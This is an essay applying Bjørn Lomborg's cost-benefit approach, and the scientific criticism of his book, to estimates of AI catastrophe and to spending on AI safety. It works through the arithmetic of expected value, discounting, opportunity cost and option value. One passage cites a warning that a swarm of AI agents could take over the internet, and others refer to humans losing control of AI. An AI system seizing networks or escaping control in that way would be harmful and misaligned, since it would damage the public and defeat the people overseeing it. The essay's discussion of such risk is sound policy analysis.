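# Lomborg's Cost-Benefit Critique Applied to AI Catastrophe Estimates and Safety Spending

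## The two disputes and the calculation they share

In *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001), the Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg argued that most environmental alarms were overstated and that some of the favoured remedies would cost more than the harm itself. A shorter version had come out in Danish in 1998. Lomborg used long runs of official statistics to challenge the belief that the environment is in bad shape and getting worse, which was so familiar that he called it the Litany. He also weighed the costs of the remedies against their benefits. The book became a best seller, and scientists accused Lomborg of misusing data (Olsen and Andersen, 2025, *Situating Bjørn Lomborg in the History of Climate Politics*). He later founded the Copenhagen Consensus, a project in which economists rank ways to spend money on the world's problems.

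The other dispute is about artificial intelligence. People who work on AI safety try to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because someone misuses them or because nobody can control them, and several economists argue that governments and companies should spend far more on this work. The fear behind that claim became front-page news in September 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, describes a week in which warnings of human extinction, from present and former staff of the AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, dominated the world's news. The proposals that followed were mostly about slowing AI down. The argument about money is older and has had less attention. The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes it in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), where most of the cases he models justify spending at least 1% of GDP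 a year. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), call the present underinvestment "colossal". (The "p(doom)" of their title is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster.)

Lomborg used cost-benefit analysis to argue against a large programme, the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, and Jones uses it to argue for one. The result of such an analysis depends on the numbers put into it, so an admirer of Lomborg's method cannot assume that it counts against spending on AI safety.

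Nobody appears to have published a detailed application of Lomborg's book to AI. The closest work is an essay by the political scientist John Mueller (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, which compares the fear of AI with earlier prophecies. These include the expectation after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and Hans Morgenthau's judgement in 1979 that the world was moving towards nuclear war. Such a comparison may lower trust in people who predict catastrophe, but it cannot establish what a remedy would cost. Applying Lomborg to AI therefore means combining what he and his critics wrote about the environment with the newer literature in which economists, forecasters and AI companies quantify AI risk.

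### The sum, worked on a small case

Lomborg complained that in environmental debate it is often enough to point out that a problem exists. He thought that few people would accept this in matters of defence. On hearing that some State X had built a new missile, Lomborg wrote, most of us would ask how probable an attack was, how much damage the missile could do and how much a defence would cost. In a reply to his critics in *Scientific American*, Lomborg (2002) also compared the cost of acting with the other good that the same money could do. All of this fits on one line:

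benefit = fall in probability × value of what is at stake × discount factor

A measure is worthwhile if its benefit exceeds its cost, but it should come first only if no other use of the money does better. Jones's model of AI risk has more algebra but the same basic structure. The share of income worth spending depends on how large the risk is, how well spending reduces it, and how much people value their remaining years of life.

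An imaginary village of 200 people lies below an old dam. Engineers estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that the dam will burst next year and drown everyone, and they offer a $1 million repair that would remove the danger. The 1 in 1,000 is the baseline risk, the probability of the disaster over a stated period if nobody spends more on preventing it. An expected value is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. Without the repair, the expected number of deaths next year is 200 × 1/1,000, or 0.2.

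Cost-benefit analysis adds up a policy's costs and benefits in money, so the 0.2 deaths need a dollar value. US agencies use about $10 million for the value of a statistical life, the amount that people or agencies accept paying to prevent one expected death. This figure comes from what people would pay to avoid small risks, and is not the price of a particular person's life. If each of a thousand people would pay at most $10,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying (an amount called their willingness to pay), together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. At $10 million per death, the village's 0.2 deaths come to $2 million. Dividing that by the cost of the repair gives a benefit-cost ratio of 2, and a ratio above 1 means that the benefits exceed the costs.

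Jones does the same multiplication for a 1% risk of death and gets $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. That payment would protect all the remaining years of a life, so it need not come out of one year's income. But the multiplication becomes less plausible as the risk grows. At 10%, it gives $1 million a person, which most people do not have. Jones's full model accounts for this by assuming that each further dollar given up reduces a person's well-being more than the last.

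Few repairs remove a risk entirely. Suppose that half of the danger to the dam comes from earthquakes that no repair could withstand. The reducible share, meaning the fraction of the baseline risk that spending could remove, is then one half, and the risk will never fall below 5 in 10,000. Suppose too that the first $1 million lowers the risk from 10 in 10,000 to 7, and a second million lowers it only from 7 to 6. The effectiveness of spending is how much the risk falls for each further sum spent. The first million now buys a benefit of $600,000 and the second $200,000, so neither is worth its cost, although the initial danger to the village is the same as before.

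When nobody knows how well a repair would work, engineers can calculate the break-even risk reduction, the smallest fall in risk that would make the money worth spending. Dividing the $1 million by the value of what is at stake, 200 lives at $10 million each, gives 1 in 2,000. The engineers then have to judge only whether the repair would do better than that. With about 340 million Americans at stake, a $34 billion programme would break even by lowering the risk of everyone dying by just 1 in 100,000. Supporters of spending find this encouraging, and perhaps they should, but a reduction that small would also be very hard to distinguish from none.

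The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which an analyst marks down future costs and benefits. If the dam won't be in danger for thirty years, the $2 million benefit is worth about $820,000 today at a rate of 3% ($2 million divided by 1.03 thirty times) and about $1.5 million at 1%. The $1 million repair therefore passes the cost-benefit test at 1% but not at 3%.

The opportunity cost of the repair is the value of the best other use of the same money or time. If the village could instead spend the same amount on traffic lights for the main road, and they would prevent half an expected death, worth $5 million, then the repair's opportunity cost is $5 million. The repair in the original example was worth twice its price, but the village should still put up the traffic lights first.

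An unlikely but extreme outcome can dominate the expected total, which matters a great deal for AI. If there were also a 1-in-100,000 chance that the flood would destroy a city of a million people further down the valley, expected deaths would rise from 0.2 to 10.2. Nearly all of that total would come from the outcome the engineers know least about. Statisticians say a distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average in this way.

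### Where the AI case is harder

An engineer can get a figure like 1 in 1,000 from the records of other old dams. No such records exist for an AI catastrophe, which here means human extinction or a comparably lasting disaster caused by AI. Gunitsky (2026), in *We’re all going to die?*, objects on this ground to the percentages that AI researchers and executives exchanged in September 2026. Risk, in the strict sense, has a known probability distribution, while under uncertainty there are no past cases from which to build one. In Gunitsky's view, the percentages therefore express personal confidence and give an illusion of precision, though the danger may be real. This is a good objection to false precision, but it doesn't remove the need to estimate. A government that spends nothing is acting as if spending would reduce the risk by less than the break-even amount, which is also a guess about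 a probability.

People also use "catastrophe" to mean different things. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet, with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. That loss would be enormous but nowhere near extinction, so multiplying its probability by the value of every human life gives a meaningless number.

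### An exaggerated alarm and a bad remedy are different faults

Readers of both disputes tend to treat whether an alarm is exaggerated and whether a remedy is worth its cost as the same question. The original repair, which removes the whole danger, is worth twice its cost when the chance of a burst is 1 in 1,000, even if the newspapers exaggerate that chance a hundredfold and report it as 1 in 10. If the chance really is 1 in 10 but the builders are incompetent, the repair is worthless even though the alarm is justified.

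Lomborg kept the two disputes apart, at least in principle. He accepted that global warming was almost certainly happening but rejected early, radical cuts in fossil fuels as worse than the warming itself. He also wrote that incorrect fears were no reason to stop trying to improve the environment. According to Olsen and Andersen, the two parts of his case also have different sources: he took the study of long-run trends, which bears on the alarm, from the economist Julian Simon, while his weighing of costs and benefits owes more to William Nordhaus and Thomas Schelling.

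Some commentary on AI in September 2026 made the same distinction. The title of Brookings' *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* covers both sides of it. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) advises readers to take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not to accept it as cover for entrenching American companies or escalating rivalry with China. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons, which is an argument about the opportunity cost of attention rather than money.

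Jones's results show that either fault can be enough to defeat the case for spending. According to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, the best sum to spend was zero in about a third of 10 million simulations, because the risk was negligible or because the effort would not work. These are separate reasons, and evidence against one does not bear on the other.

Readers who reject a paper's estimates of the chance of catastrophe can still learn something from its comparison of remedies. A company that wants more computing power for safety research can take it from its customers or from the work that makes its models more capable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models that choice twice, once assuming a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and once assuming 25%. The threshold that determines which source costs less is the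 same in both runs. Taking the computing power from customers and using it early lowers the probability to 51% in the first run and 14% in the second. How much safety to buy does depend on the starting figure, because the same policy reduces the probability by 24 percentage points in one run and 11 in the other.

### The quantities under test

The result of the calculation for AI depends on nine quantities. Someone who puts the risk at zero needs evidence for each of them as much as someone who puts it at 10% does.

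- Trend data: long-run records of what AI systems can do and of the harm they have caused. These were Lomborg's favourite kind of evidence, and it is an open question how much they can reveal about an event that has never happened.
- Baseline risk, always with its period. A 5% chance by 2030 and a 5% chance by 2100 are very different claims.
- The reducible share. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster and says that people's choices change the odds. Jones starts from the assumption that spending could remove half of the risk.
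- The effectiveness of spending. Jones's starting value is that a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The value at stake, which may cover only people now alive or also those who would have lived later.
- The discount rate.
- Current spending, because the first million usually buys more than the hundredth. Growiec and Prettner put spending on AI safety at close to zero percent of world GDP.
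- The cost of slowing AI. Amodei regards slowing as a remedy beyond "just investing in risk prevention", and its price is delay to whatever good AI would do. He himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.
- The rank of AI safety among other uses of the money. In 2002 Lomborg's rival to the Kyoto Protocol was clean water and sanitation for everyone on earth, which he reckoned would cost no more than a single year of the treaty and save two million lives a year.

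## How Lomborg argued from statistics and costs

In February 1997, Lomborg read an interview in *Wired* with the economist Julian Simon. Simon held that most gloom about the environment came from preconceptions and poor statistics, and that anyone could check this because he used only official figures. Lomborg, an old Greenpeace member who taught statistics at Aarhus University, thought this was right-wing propaganda. That autumn he and ten of his sharpest students set out to refute it. They found that some of Simon's claims were wrong, but a surprising number were right, including that the air in rich countries was getting cleaner and that hunger in poor countries was falling.

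Olsen and Andersen note that Simon had also attacked what he called the conventional litany in that interview. The Economist's *The litany and the heretic* (2002), a defence of Lomborg, breaks the Litany into four fears: natural resources are running out, a growing population has less and less to eat, species, forests and fish stocks are disappearing, and air and water are ever more polluted. The magazine also summarised Lomborg's method as asking whether there is a problem, how bad it is, what it would cost to fix and whether that is the best use of the money. The summary is fair but omits the checking, which took most of the labour. In practice he worked in seven steps, four to test an alarm and three to test a remedy.

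### Long, worldwide, official series

Lomborg wanted figures that covered the whole world, went back as far as records exist and came from bodies that both sides trusted, mainly UN agencies and the World Bank. Forests are the best-known case. In a television debate, Lomborg and Lester Brown, head of the Worldwatch Institute, an American environmental research group, disagreed about whether the world had lost forest since 1950. They agreed that a yearbook from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) would settle the question. In the FAO's figures, forest area rose 7%, from 40.24 million km² in 1950 to 43.04 million in 1994. Lomborg offered Brown a bet, which Brown declined.

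As a share of the world's land, Lomborg's figures for the same forests rise only 3%, from 30.04% to 30.89%, so more than half of the apparent gain seems to come from a larger total land area in the tables. Lomborg wrote in a note that forests had probably neither declined nor increased significantly. The long series therefore does not show the significant decline in forest area that Worldwatch reported for "recent decades". But another of his notes cites a different FAO publication, which gives a loss of 1.8 million km² between 1980 and 1995, about 5% of the total. Worldwatch thus had some official support, and whether forests declined depends on the series and the starting year.

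Lomborg insisted on worldwide figures because anyone can find a country to fit any story. Over ten years, daily calories per person fell by 21% in Burundi and rose by 26% in Chad, while the average for developing countries rose by 8%. Using long series similarly makes it harder to pick convenient years. The writer Isaac Asimov, worried about global warming, reported that very violent Atlantic hurricanes had blown on 8.5 days a year from 1947 to 1969, 2.1 days a year from 1970 to 1987 and 9.4 days a year in 1988–1989. The last period covers only two years. Lomborg found that the two years before it had 0 and 0.6 such days, and the two years after it had 1 and 1.2. Applying his approach to AI requires worldwide counts of harm, made in the same way by a body that both sides trust, for long enough to show a trend.

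Lomborg distinguished "things are getting better" from "things are fine", though readers often took the first to mean the second. The share of people in developing countries who were starving fell from 35% in 1970 to 18% in 1996, and people at his lectures kept citing the 18% to refute him. He answered that the fall is a fact about the world, while the judgement that 18% is too many concerns how the world ought to be. He shared that judgement, and called the UN's forecast that 680 million people would still be starving in 2010 "obviously not good enough". On his own account, then, an improving trend does not justify doing nothing. It suggests that the present approach works, though perhaps too slowly, and leaves open how much to spend on the remaining problem.

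### Tracing a claim to its source

In 1997 the conservation group WWF announced that the world had lost two-thirds of its forests forever, and cited its own new research. Most estimates Lomborg knew of were nearer 20%. When he telephoned WWF in England to ask for the report, the two people responsible for the press release told him that no report had ever existed. The figures had come from a researcher at the World Conservation Monitoring Centre. They used maximum estimates and counted northern forests in the original forest area but not in the present one. WWF later reduced its estimate of the loss from 62.3% to 49.8%.

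A widely used textbook cited the World Bank as finding that 40% of the world's population lived with chronic water shortages. With the Bank's help, Lomborg traced this to a hastily written press release. Most of the people in the 40% had no access to clean water or sanitation because they lacked pipes, not because water was scarce. The memo behind the press release put the share of people affected by the supposed water crisis at about 4%.

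Finding that a number has no source removes the reason to believe it but doesn't supply the right number. Lomborg could replace WWF's unsourced forest figure with other estimates, but these covered three centuries at most, while WWF was writing about the original forest. The corresponding step for an AI catastrophe percentage is to ask who first produced it, from what evidence, and for which outcome and period.

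### How far away the threshold is

Lester Brown warned that farmers in every country would eventually be unable to keep raising grain yields. Lomborg agreed that this was obviously true but complained that Brown never showed how far away the limit was. He made the same complaint about Worldwatch's remark that a fixed area of farmland, shared among ever more people, must at some point become too small to feed them. There is a minimum area of farmland per person, but the warning is of little use without figures for that minimum, the remaining margin and the likely date of reaching it.

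Lomborg's figure for the minimum land needed to feed one person, taken from Simon, was 36 square metres under artificial light. That is technically interesting but hardly a plan for feeding the world. The FAO's projection that land for growing food would become less scarce up to 2030 supports his argument much better.

Environmental writers have often used Easter Island to illustrate where the whole planet is heading. The islanders cut down their palm forest, food production declined, and warfare and hunger apparently reduced the population by 80%. Lomborg replied that this proves only that such a crash is possible. Of about 10,000 Pacific islands, just twelve seem to have suffered a decline or crash, and Easter Island depended on an unusually slow-growing palm that took 40 to 60 years to mature. This frequency is more informative than a single vivid example, but Lomborg could estimate it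 only because there were thousands of other islands to count. For a warning that people could lose control of AI, the matching questions are at what measurable level of ability this would happen and how far today's systems are from that level.

### Old forecasts and the bet on metals

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report based on a computer model of the world economy, sold more than thirty million copies. It gave dates by which gold (1981), silver and mercury (1985), and zinc (1990) would run out, but none of them has. The dates applied only if use kept growing and nobody added to the reserves known in 1972, but Lomborg treated them as unconditional predictions.

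His other favourite was the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich. In 1970 Ehrlich published an imaginary report from 2000, in which the United States had 22.6 million inhabitants, each living on 2,400 calories a day. A 1974 book by Paul and Anne Ehrlich is a fairer test, because the report was fiction. In the book they wrote that before 1985 mankind would enter "a genuine age of scarcity" in food, fresh water, copper, paper and much else.

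Simon had already got Ehrlich to bet on such a forecast. According to Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, Simon let Ehrlich pick any resources and any future date. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and worked out how much of each they could have bought for $200 in 1980. If the same quantities cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference; if they cost less, Ehrlich would pay. All five prices fell. Metal that had cost $1,000 in 1980 cost about $424 in 1990, in 1980 dollars, so Ehrlich owed $576.07.

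The bet made Simon famous, but it covered only ten years, which is short by Lomborg's own standard. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, examined the prices of the same five metals from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most such bets, and by a wide margin. Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon Ehrlich Bet* reports that the data researcher Hannah Ritchie found the winner changed from decade to decade, while prices in 2022 were not much different from those in 1900. The world's population multiplied over that period without a lasting rise in prices, which counts against Ehrlich's theory of scarcity, but the record doesn't show that metals keep getting cheaper either. The bet is better evidence of Simon's willingness to risk being wrong than of the long-run trend in prices.

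A forecast can also fail because people heeded it. Lomborg accepted that worry had "undoubtedly" influenced policy on air pollution over the previous thirty years. But London's air had been getting cleaner since the late nineteenth century, and he attributed most of the twentieth-century improvement to changes in infrastructure and fuel. The Economist, though sympathetic, remarked that the book gives environmental policy little credit for the improvements without arguing the point. How have earlier forecasts that gave dates turned out, both those made by people who now predict an AI catastrophe and those made by people who dismiss it?

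### Why bad news spreads

Lomborg thought people kept believing forecasts he found so poor because of what happens to environmental research on its way to the public. He considered the primary research itself generally competent and balanced. In most countries people think the environment is worse elsewhere than in their own country, so he argued that their fears come mostly from what they hear rather than what they see.

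Lomborg began with researchers' incentives. A scientist who finds no problem in a field has finished the job, whereas one who finds a possible disaster gives society a good reason to pay for more research. Around 1980, forests in central Europe lost a lot of foliage, and German scientists blamed industrial pollution and predicted serious damage wherever acid rain fell. Large research programmes followed across the Western world. Some of Norway's leading acid-rain scientists later wrote that possible harm to forest growth was the main reason they could get so much money. After ten years the fear had disappeared, because acid rain turned out to damage trees only under very rare conditions. Lomborg still thought the research was worth doing, but he argued that the public had meanwhile heard ten years of partial and mostly alarming results.

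Campaign groups need members and donations, and the worse they make things look, the more easily they can persuade people to spend money on the environment rather than on hospitals. Business lobbies have the opposite interest, but the public already allows for that. In an American poll that Lomborg cites, 78% of people trusted environmental groups to protect the environment, against 38% for business. The media then choose stories for their drama and conflict. Lomborg quotes a newspaper editor who said that "producing a paper is a question of distorting proportions".

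Exaggeration of this kind doesn't require anyone to lie, and Lomborg said that it was nobody's fault. He also conceded that an interest in exaggerating is only a theoretical reason to expect exaggeration, so he had to check the figures as well. Knowing a source's motive can help a reader decide where to look for errors, but it doesn't show that a claim is false. The acid-rain scientists had the same motive before they knew the answer, and would have had it if the forests had died. With AI too, a reader can ask what the source of an estimate stands to gain from a high or low figure.

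### Counting benefits as well as harms

For the other half of his method, Lomborg relied on William Nordhaus, an economist who later won a Nobel prize for combining models of the climate and the economy. Olsen and Andersen count fifteen references to Nordhaus in the book's analysis of the cost of cutting carbon dioxide. Simon trusted markets to deal with scarcity and pollution by themselves, while Nordhaus wanted governments to step in where markets ignore a harm, above all with a carbon tax that would start low and rise. Simon used figures about the past and present, whereas Nordhaus used mathematical models of the future, which he called "highly speculative". Lomborg's figures for the cost of climate policy therefore depend on a model's assumptions, unlike his figures on forests, which anyone can look up.

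A cost-benefit analysis has to include the good effects of a change as well as the bad ones. Lomborg quotes a 1975 *Newsweek* article that warned global cooling would reduce harvests but mentioned no advantages of a colder world. Yet if warming spreads malaria, cooling should reduce it, and if cooling shortens the growing season, warming should lengthen it.

Lomborg used figures for American deaths from extreme temperatures. Over six years (1987–1989 and 1994–1996), 4,131 people died of excessive cold and 2,114 of excessive heat. He concluded that in a warmer United States the fall in cold deaths would greatly outweigh the rise in heat deaths. The totals alone do not establish this, because they do not show how many deaths of each kind an extra degree would cause or prevent. He had better evidence for Britain, where he cited researchers who compared the changes directly and expected the fall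 in winter deaths to more than offset the extra deaths in heat waves. He did not dispute that the costs of warming would exceed the benefits for the world as a whole. Applied to AI, his argument raises the question of whether an estimate of the harm is accompanied by an equally careful estimate of the benefits, including the lives that AI might save.

### What the remedy achieves for its cost

The smallest example in the book is a recyclable toothbrush, which an American company sold at $17.50 for four. Lomborg calculated that if everyone in the United States used four a year, the country would reduce its municipal waste by 0.02% at a cost of more than $4 billion a year. The toothbrush does reduce waste, as its maker claimed, but nobody had compared the reduction with the price.

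Lomborg treated the Kyoto Protocol in the same way. Lomborg (2002) put its cost at $150 billion to $350 billion a year and its effect at a six-year delay of warming in 2100, which means that the world would be as warm in 2100 as it would otherwise have been in 2094. (His critics answered that Kyoto was only meant as a first step.)

To express the value of years of delay in dollars, Lomborg used estimates by Nordhaus and his co-author Joseph Boyer. They estimated that global warming would cost a total of $5 trillion if governments did nothing and about $8.5 trillion if governments held worldwide emissions steady, because the cuts would cost more than the damage they prevented. Lomborg counted the $3.5 trillion difference as the extra cost of that policy, and he found extra costs of $3 trillion to $33 trillion across a range of stricter and looser policies.

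Lomborg was right to compare the total cost with a policy to the total cost without it, because no policy would prevent all of the $5 trillion of damage. He did not use the models to argue for doing nothing, and he quotes the economists' conclusion that the best policy was a "relatively modest" control of carbon dioxide. All of these sums depend on the discount rate, because most of the damage lies far in the future. A programme of AI safety would similarly be judged by how far it lowers the probability of catastrophe, or how long it delays one, for each billion dollars spent a year.

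### What else the money could buy

Lomborg argued that nobody in practice wants an environment with no pollution at all, because the last traces would cost far too much to remove. He drew on Simon's observation that people washing dishes only dilute the dirt to an acceptable level, then stop because they would rather spend their time on other things.

Lomborg's main example was a plan for clean water and sanitation, which he preferred to Kyoto. He estimated that the plan would have a one-time cost of less than $200 billion, save lives, and prevent half a billion serious illnesses a year. He compared the two because global warming would mainly hurt poor countries, so he regarded Kyoto as a way of helping them and asked whether it was the best one available. Kyoto's cost would also recur every year, and Lomborg pointed out that the same sum could do something equally good in each following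 year.

The British environmentalist Tom Burke called this a false choice and said, "We must and can do both." The Economist answered that democratic politics consists of such choices. The magazine is right that the same money can't be spent twice, but Burke also had a point, because a government that abandons Kyoto need not spend the savings on water pipes. Lomborg's ranking, like those of his later Copenhagen Consensus, is most useful to someone who controls both budgets. Anyone who proposes spending more or less on AI safety should be able to name the best alternative use of the money and researchers, and explain why they would actually go to it.

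## What critics found wrong, and the tests that follow

*What Happened to the Skeptical Environmentalist* (Schoenbrod and Wilson, 2002), a defence of Lomborg by a law professor and a law student, quotes Michael Grubb's review of Lomborg's book in *Science*. Grubb found Lomborg's case that the environment was in many respects getting better "compelling", but disputed his conclusions about policy. Other scientists were much harsher, but the criticisms most useful for judging AI estimates resemble Grubb's in that they concern how Lomborg got from his figures to his conclusions.

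The best-known attack came in January 2002, when *Scientific American* published eleven pages of criticism of Lomborg's book. In *Misleading Math about the Earth*, the magazine's editor, Rennie, introduced reviews by four specialists: Stephen Schneider on global warming, John Holdren on energy, John Bongaarts on population and Thomas Lovejoy on biodiversity. Lomborg published a one-page reply in the magazine and a much longer one online, and the magazine then answered his replies.

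### A range on one side only

Lomborg put the damage from global warming at $5 trillion and the cost of trying to control it at $3 trillion to $33 trillion. Schneider asked why Lomborg gave a range for the cost but not for the damage. The economists whose papers Lomborg used acknowledged that the damage could range from a net benefit to a catastrophic loss. In the online magazine Grist, Schneider added that the same economists generally thought the damage was much more uncertain than the cost of control.

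Lomborg replied that $5 trillion was the mean estimate from Nordhaus's model, and that he had to give a range for the cost because governments could carry out the policy in many ways. He was right about the range, which reflected differences between stricter and looser policies, not uncertainty about the cost of any one of them. But that means he gave no measure of uncertainty for either the damage or the cost, which is arguably worse than what Schneider accused him of. In Scientific American's *A Response to Lomborg's Rebuttal*, Rennie pointed out that Nordhaus's publications contain a wide range of values for the damage.

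The cost of cutting emissions was uncertain too. Schneider cited engineers at five US Department of Energy laboratories, who had suggested that replacing inefficient equipment could cut some emissions and save money, because the fuel savings would exceed the price of the equipment. Lomborg discussed such studies but sided with economists, who objected that engineers leave out the indirect effects of regulation on production. He also cited studies in which a carbon tax reduces output even if the government uses the revenue to cut other taxes. Two economists, FitzRoy and Smith (2002), replied in *Welfare, Growth and Environment* that these studies assume there is no unemployment. Where there is some, they argued, gradually moving taxes from labour to fuel can reduce both pollution and unemployment. Their result also depends on assumptions, but it shows that a cost estimate from one family of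 models is no more reliable than a damage estimate from one model.

Holdren found the most striking case of Lomborg leaving out a range of estimates. Lomborg had written that the carbon dioxide from coal-fired electricity "probably" cost society 0.64 cents per kilowatt-hour. Holdren looked up the source and reported in Scientific American's *A Response to Bjørn Lomborg's Response to My Critique of His Energy Chapter* that this figure was some sort of average of estimates. They ran from at least 8 times smaller to at least 150 times larger, or from about 0.08 cents to 96 cents, a range wide enough for coal to be either cheap or ruinously expensive. The source also contained a warning that all the studies behind it considered such estimates too uncertain to add to the other social costs of electricity.

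### Guesses that look like measurements

Schneider complained that Lomborg, a statistician, never clearly explained the difference between frequentist and subjective probabilities. Anyone can check a frequentist probability, such as the chance of throwing a six, by throwing a die many times. The chance that the world will warm by more than 4°C this century is subjective, because the century happens only once and people have to judge the probability. Statisticians call such judgements Bayesian when people revise them systematically as evidence comes in. Lomborg called some outcomes "plausible" without giving a probability. He also declared the lowest of six emissions scenarios the likely one, although the experts who wrote them for the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had judged all six "equally sound".

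Lomborg answered that defining "plausible" mathematically would be spurious when nobody could know the exact probabilities. Rennie conceded that Schneider had overstated one charge, since the book did give probabilities for the melting of the West Antarctic ice sheet and the shutdown of the ocean circulation that drives the Gulf Stream.

Schneider was frustrated that the IPCC had refused to put subjective probabilities on future temperatures, because politicians then had to make up their own. He approved of the IPCC working group that defined "likely" as a 66 to 90% chance. His standard was to do the analysis, then give a number and admit that it is a judgement. Percentage estimates of AI catastrophe could meet this standard, which would partly answer Gunitsky's objection that they give an illusion of precision.

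A precise figure can also lack a clear definition. Lomborg wrote that 43% of American energy use "is wasted", a figure he took from a college textbook. Holdren replied that "waste" could mean energy that never reaches the cooking pot, the gap between a machine's performance and the best that physics allows, or what users could save at a profit with current technology. Without choosing one of these definitions, Lomborg could not know whether the right figure was 20% or 80%. Similarly, someone who estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe without defining "catastrophe" cannot know what the right figure is.

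### Selective quotation and easy opponents

Lomborg wrote that the ecologist Paul Colinvaux "admits" that the rate of extinction is "incalculable". Colinvaux had written that "an incalculable and unprecedented number of species" were rapidly becoming extinct, meaning that the number was vast. When Lovejoy pointed this out, Lomborg defended the quotation. The error is tiny, but Rennie reasonably thought that Lomborg's refusal to correct it made the rest of the book harder to trust.

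Another case is embarrassing because Lomborg, who had telephoned WWF to trace a number, relied here on an article by a staff news writer at *Science*. He reported that when programmers at Britain's Hadley Centre improved the treatment of clouds in a climate model, its predicted warming fell from 5.2°C to 1.9°C. The researchers had warned in their own paper that the revised treatment was more detailed but "not necessarily more accurate". Lomborg replied that he ought to be able to rely on *Science*, and that newer evidence supported the lower figure. According to Schneider, later versions of the same model supported the view that severe changes were a strong possibility.

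Schneider also objected that most of the book's nearly 3,000 citations were to secondary literature and the media. The biologists Stuart Pimm and Jeff Harvey made a similar complaint in *Nature*. Schoenbrod and Wilson answer that Lomborg cited newspapers mainly to show what the public was hearing, and that nobody can survey the state of the planet from primary research alone. They add that over half the citations in a recent book by Pimm were to sources that weren't peer-reviewed. This is a good defence of secondary sources in general (the IPCC's reports are secondary too), but it doesn't cover the Hadley Centre paper, where the researchers' warning was lost before it reached Lomborg.

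Holdren mainly complained that Lomborg had chosen an easy opponent. Lomborg spent most of his chapter on energy refuting the claim that the world is running out of energy, which few environmentalists believed. Holdren and others had argued since the early 1970s that the world was "running out of environment", meaning the capacity of air, water and soil to absorb the effects of producing and using energy. *Bjorn again* (Prospect, 2002) described this as the oldest trick of the trade, finding the extremists among your opponents and quoting them.

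Schoenbrod and Wilson reply that journalists and campaigners kept repeating the extreme claims, that the public believed them, and that eminent scientists had mostly kept quiet about it. They have a point, because someone who wants to correct public opinion has to deal with what the public believes. But refuting a popular claim does not refute the research, and Lomborg often wrote as if it did. In the case of energy, showing that coal and oil are plentiful even strengthened the case for worrying about global warming. As the *Prospect* essayist observed, if fossil fuels were about to run out, their price would rise and people would switch to something else.

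### Averages, and losses that nobody can undo

Egypt had a manageable 68 people per square kilometre by Lomborg's method. Bongaarts left out the unirrigated desert and got 2,000. Lomborg answered that the Netherlands was far more crowded than India, which suggests that crowding need not make a country poor. Bongaarts counted only farmable land and got 385 people per square kilometre for the Netherlands, 437 for India and 1,919 for Egypt. On that measure, the contrast between the Netherlands and India mostly disappears, and Egypt is far more crowded than its average density suggests.

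FitzRoy and Smith found the same fault in Lomborg's account of welfare. World incomes were rising overall, but the less globalised developing countries, with a third of the world's population, had grown poorer for a decade. GDP also leaves out the depletion of natural resources, so a country that cuts down its forests and sells the timber records the income but not the loss of forest. The economist Partha Dasgupta subtracted such losses and found that wealth per head fell between 1970 and 1993 for the poorest third of the world's people, although GDP per head grew in many poor countries. Lomborg could fairly say that he had drawn special attention to Africa's worse situation, but this does not address GDP's omission of resource losses.

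An average over possible futures can also mislead. Lomborg stated flatly that global warming would not decrease food production. FitzRoy and Smith asked what would happen if long droughts struck the main grain regions of Asia and North America at the same time, which no climate model could exclude. Nordhaus and Boyer had allowed for an unlikely, permanent loss of income, but the reviewers thought they had not adequately allowed for this more probable disaster and its effect on the price of food for the poor.

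The fiercest argument about presentation concerned species extinction. Lomborg expected the world to lose 0.7% of all species over fifty years, which he accepted was about 1,500 times the natural rate. Both figures describe the same loss, but the percentage makes it look much smaller. Rennie compared the percentage to a report that AIDS had killed only 0.05% of humanity in 2001, when it killed three million people. Schoenbrod and Wilson call this a dispute about whether the glass is half empty or half full, in which each side prefers the description that suits its policy. The critics also disagreed with each other about the number. Rennie wrote that most environmental biologists, including E. O. Wilson, favoured roughly 0.7%, while FitzRoy and Smith cited E. O. Wilson in support of a rate about ten times higher.

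Lovejoy considered it crucial that extinction is irreversible, whereas people can at least in theory reverse deforestation and acid rain. Neither description includes this point. Lomborg expected the pressure on species to ease by 2100 as poor countries grew rich. Rennie answered that this would be a reason to protect species urgently, because any that died out before then would never return.

FitzRoy and Smith noted that cost-benefit analysis can account for irreversibility by including an option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose that draining a wetland has an 80% chance of gaining $10 million and a 20% chance of permanently losing $20 million. Draining it now has an expected value of $8 million minus $4 million, or $4 million. If a year's study, costing $1 million including the delay, would reveal which outcome to expect, the owner could drain the wetland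 only if it was safe. That plan is worth $8 million minus $1 million, or $7 million, which is $3 million more than draining now. But if engineers could repair most of the damage and reduce the possible loss to $1 million, draining at once would be worth $7.8 million, more than waiting. The case for caution therefore depends on how permanent the loss is and whether waiting would provide useful information.

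### Who cleaned London's air?

Lovejoy accused Lomborg of leaving out what happens between a warning and the improvement that follows, when scientists investigate the problem and suggest policies. Lomborg reported only the warning and the improvement, and concluded that the warning had been exaggerated. If Lovejoy is right, some of the improving trends in the book are evidence that warnings lead to improvements.

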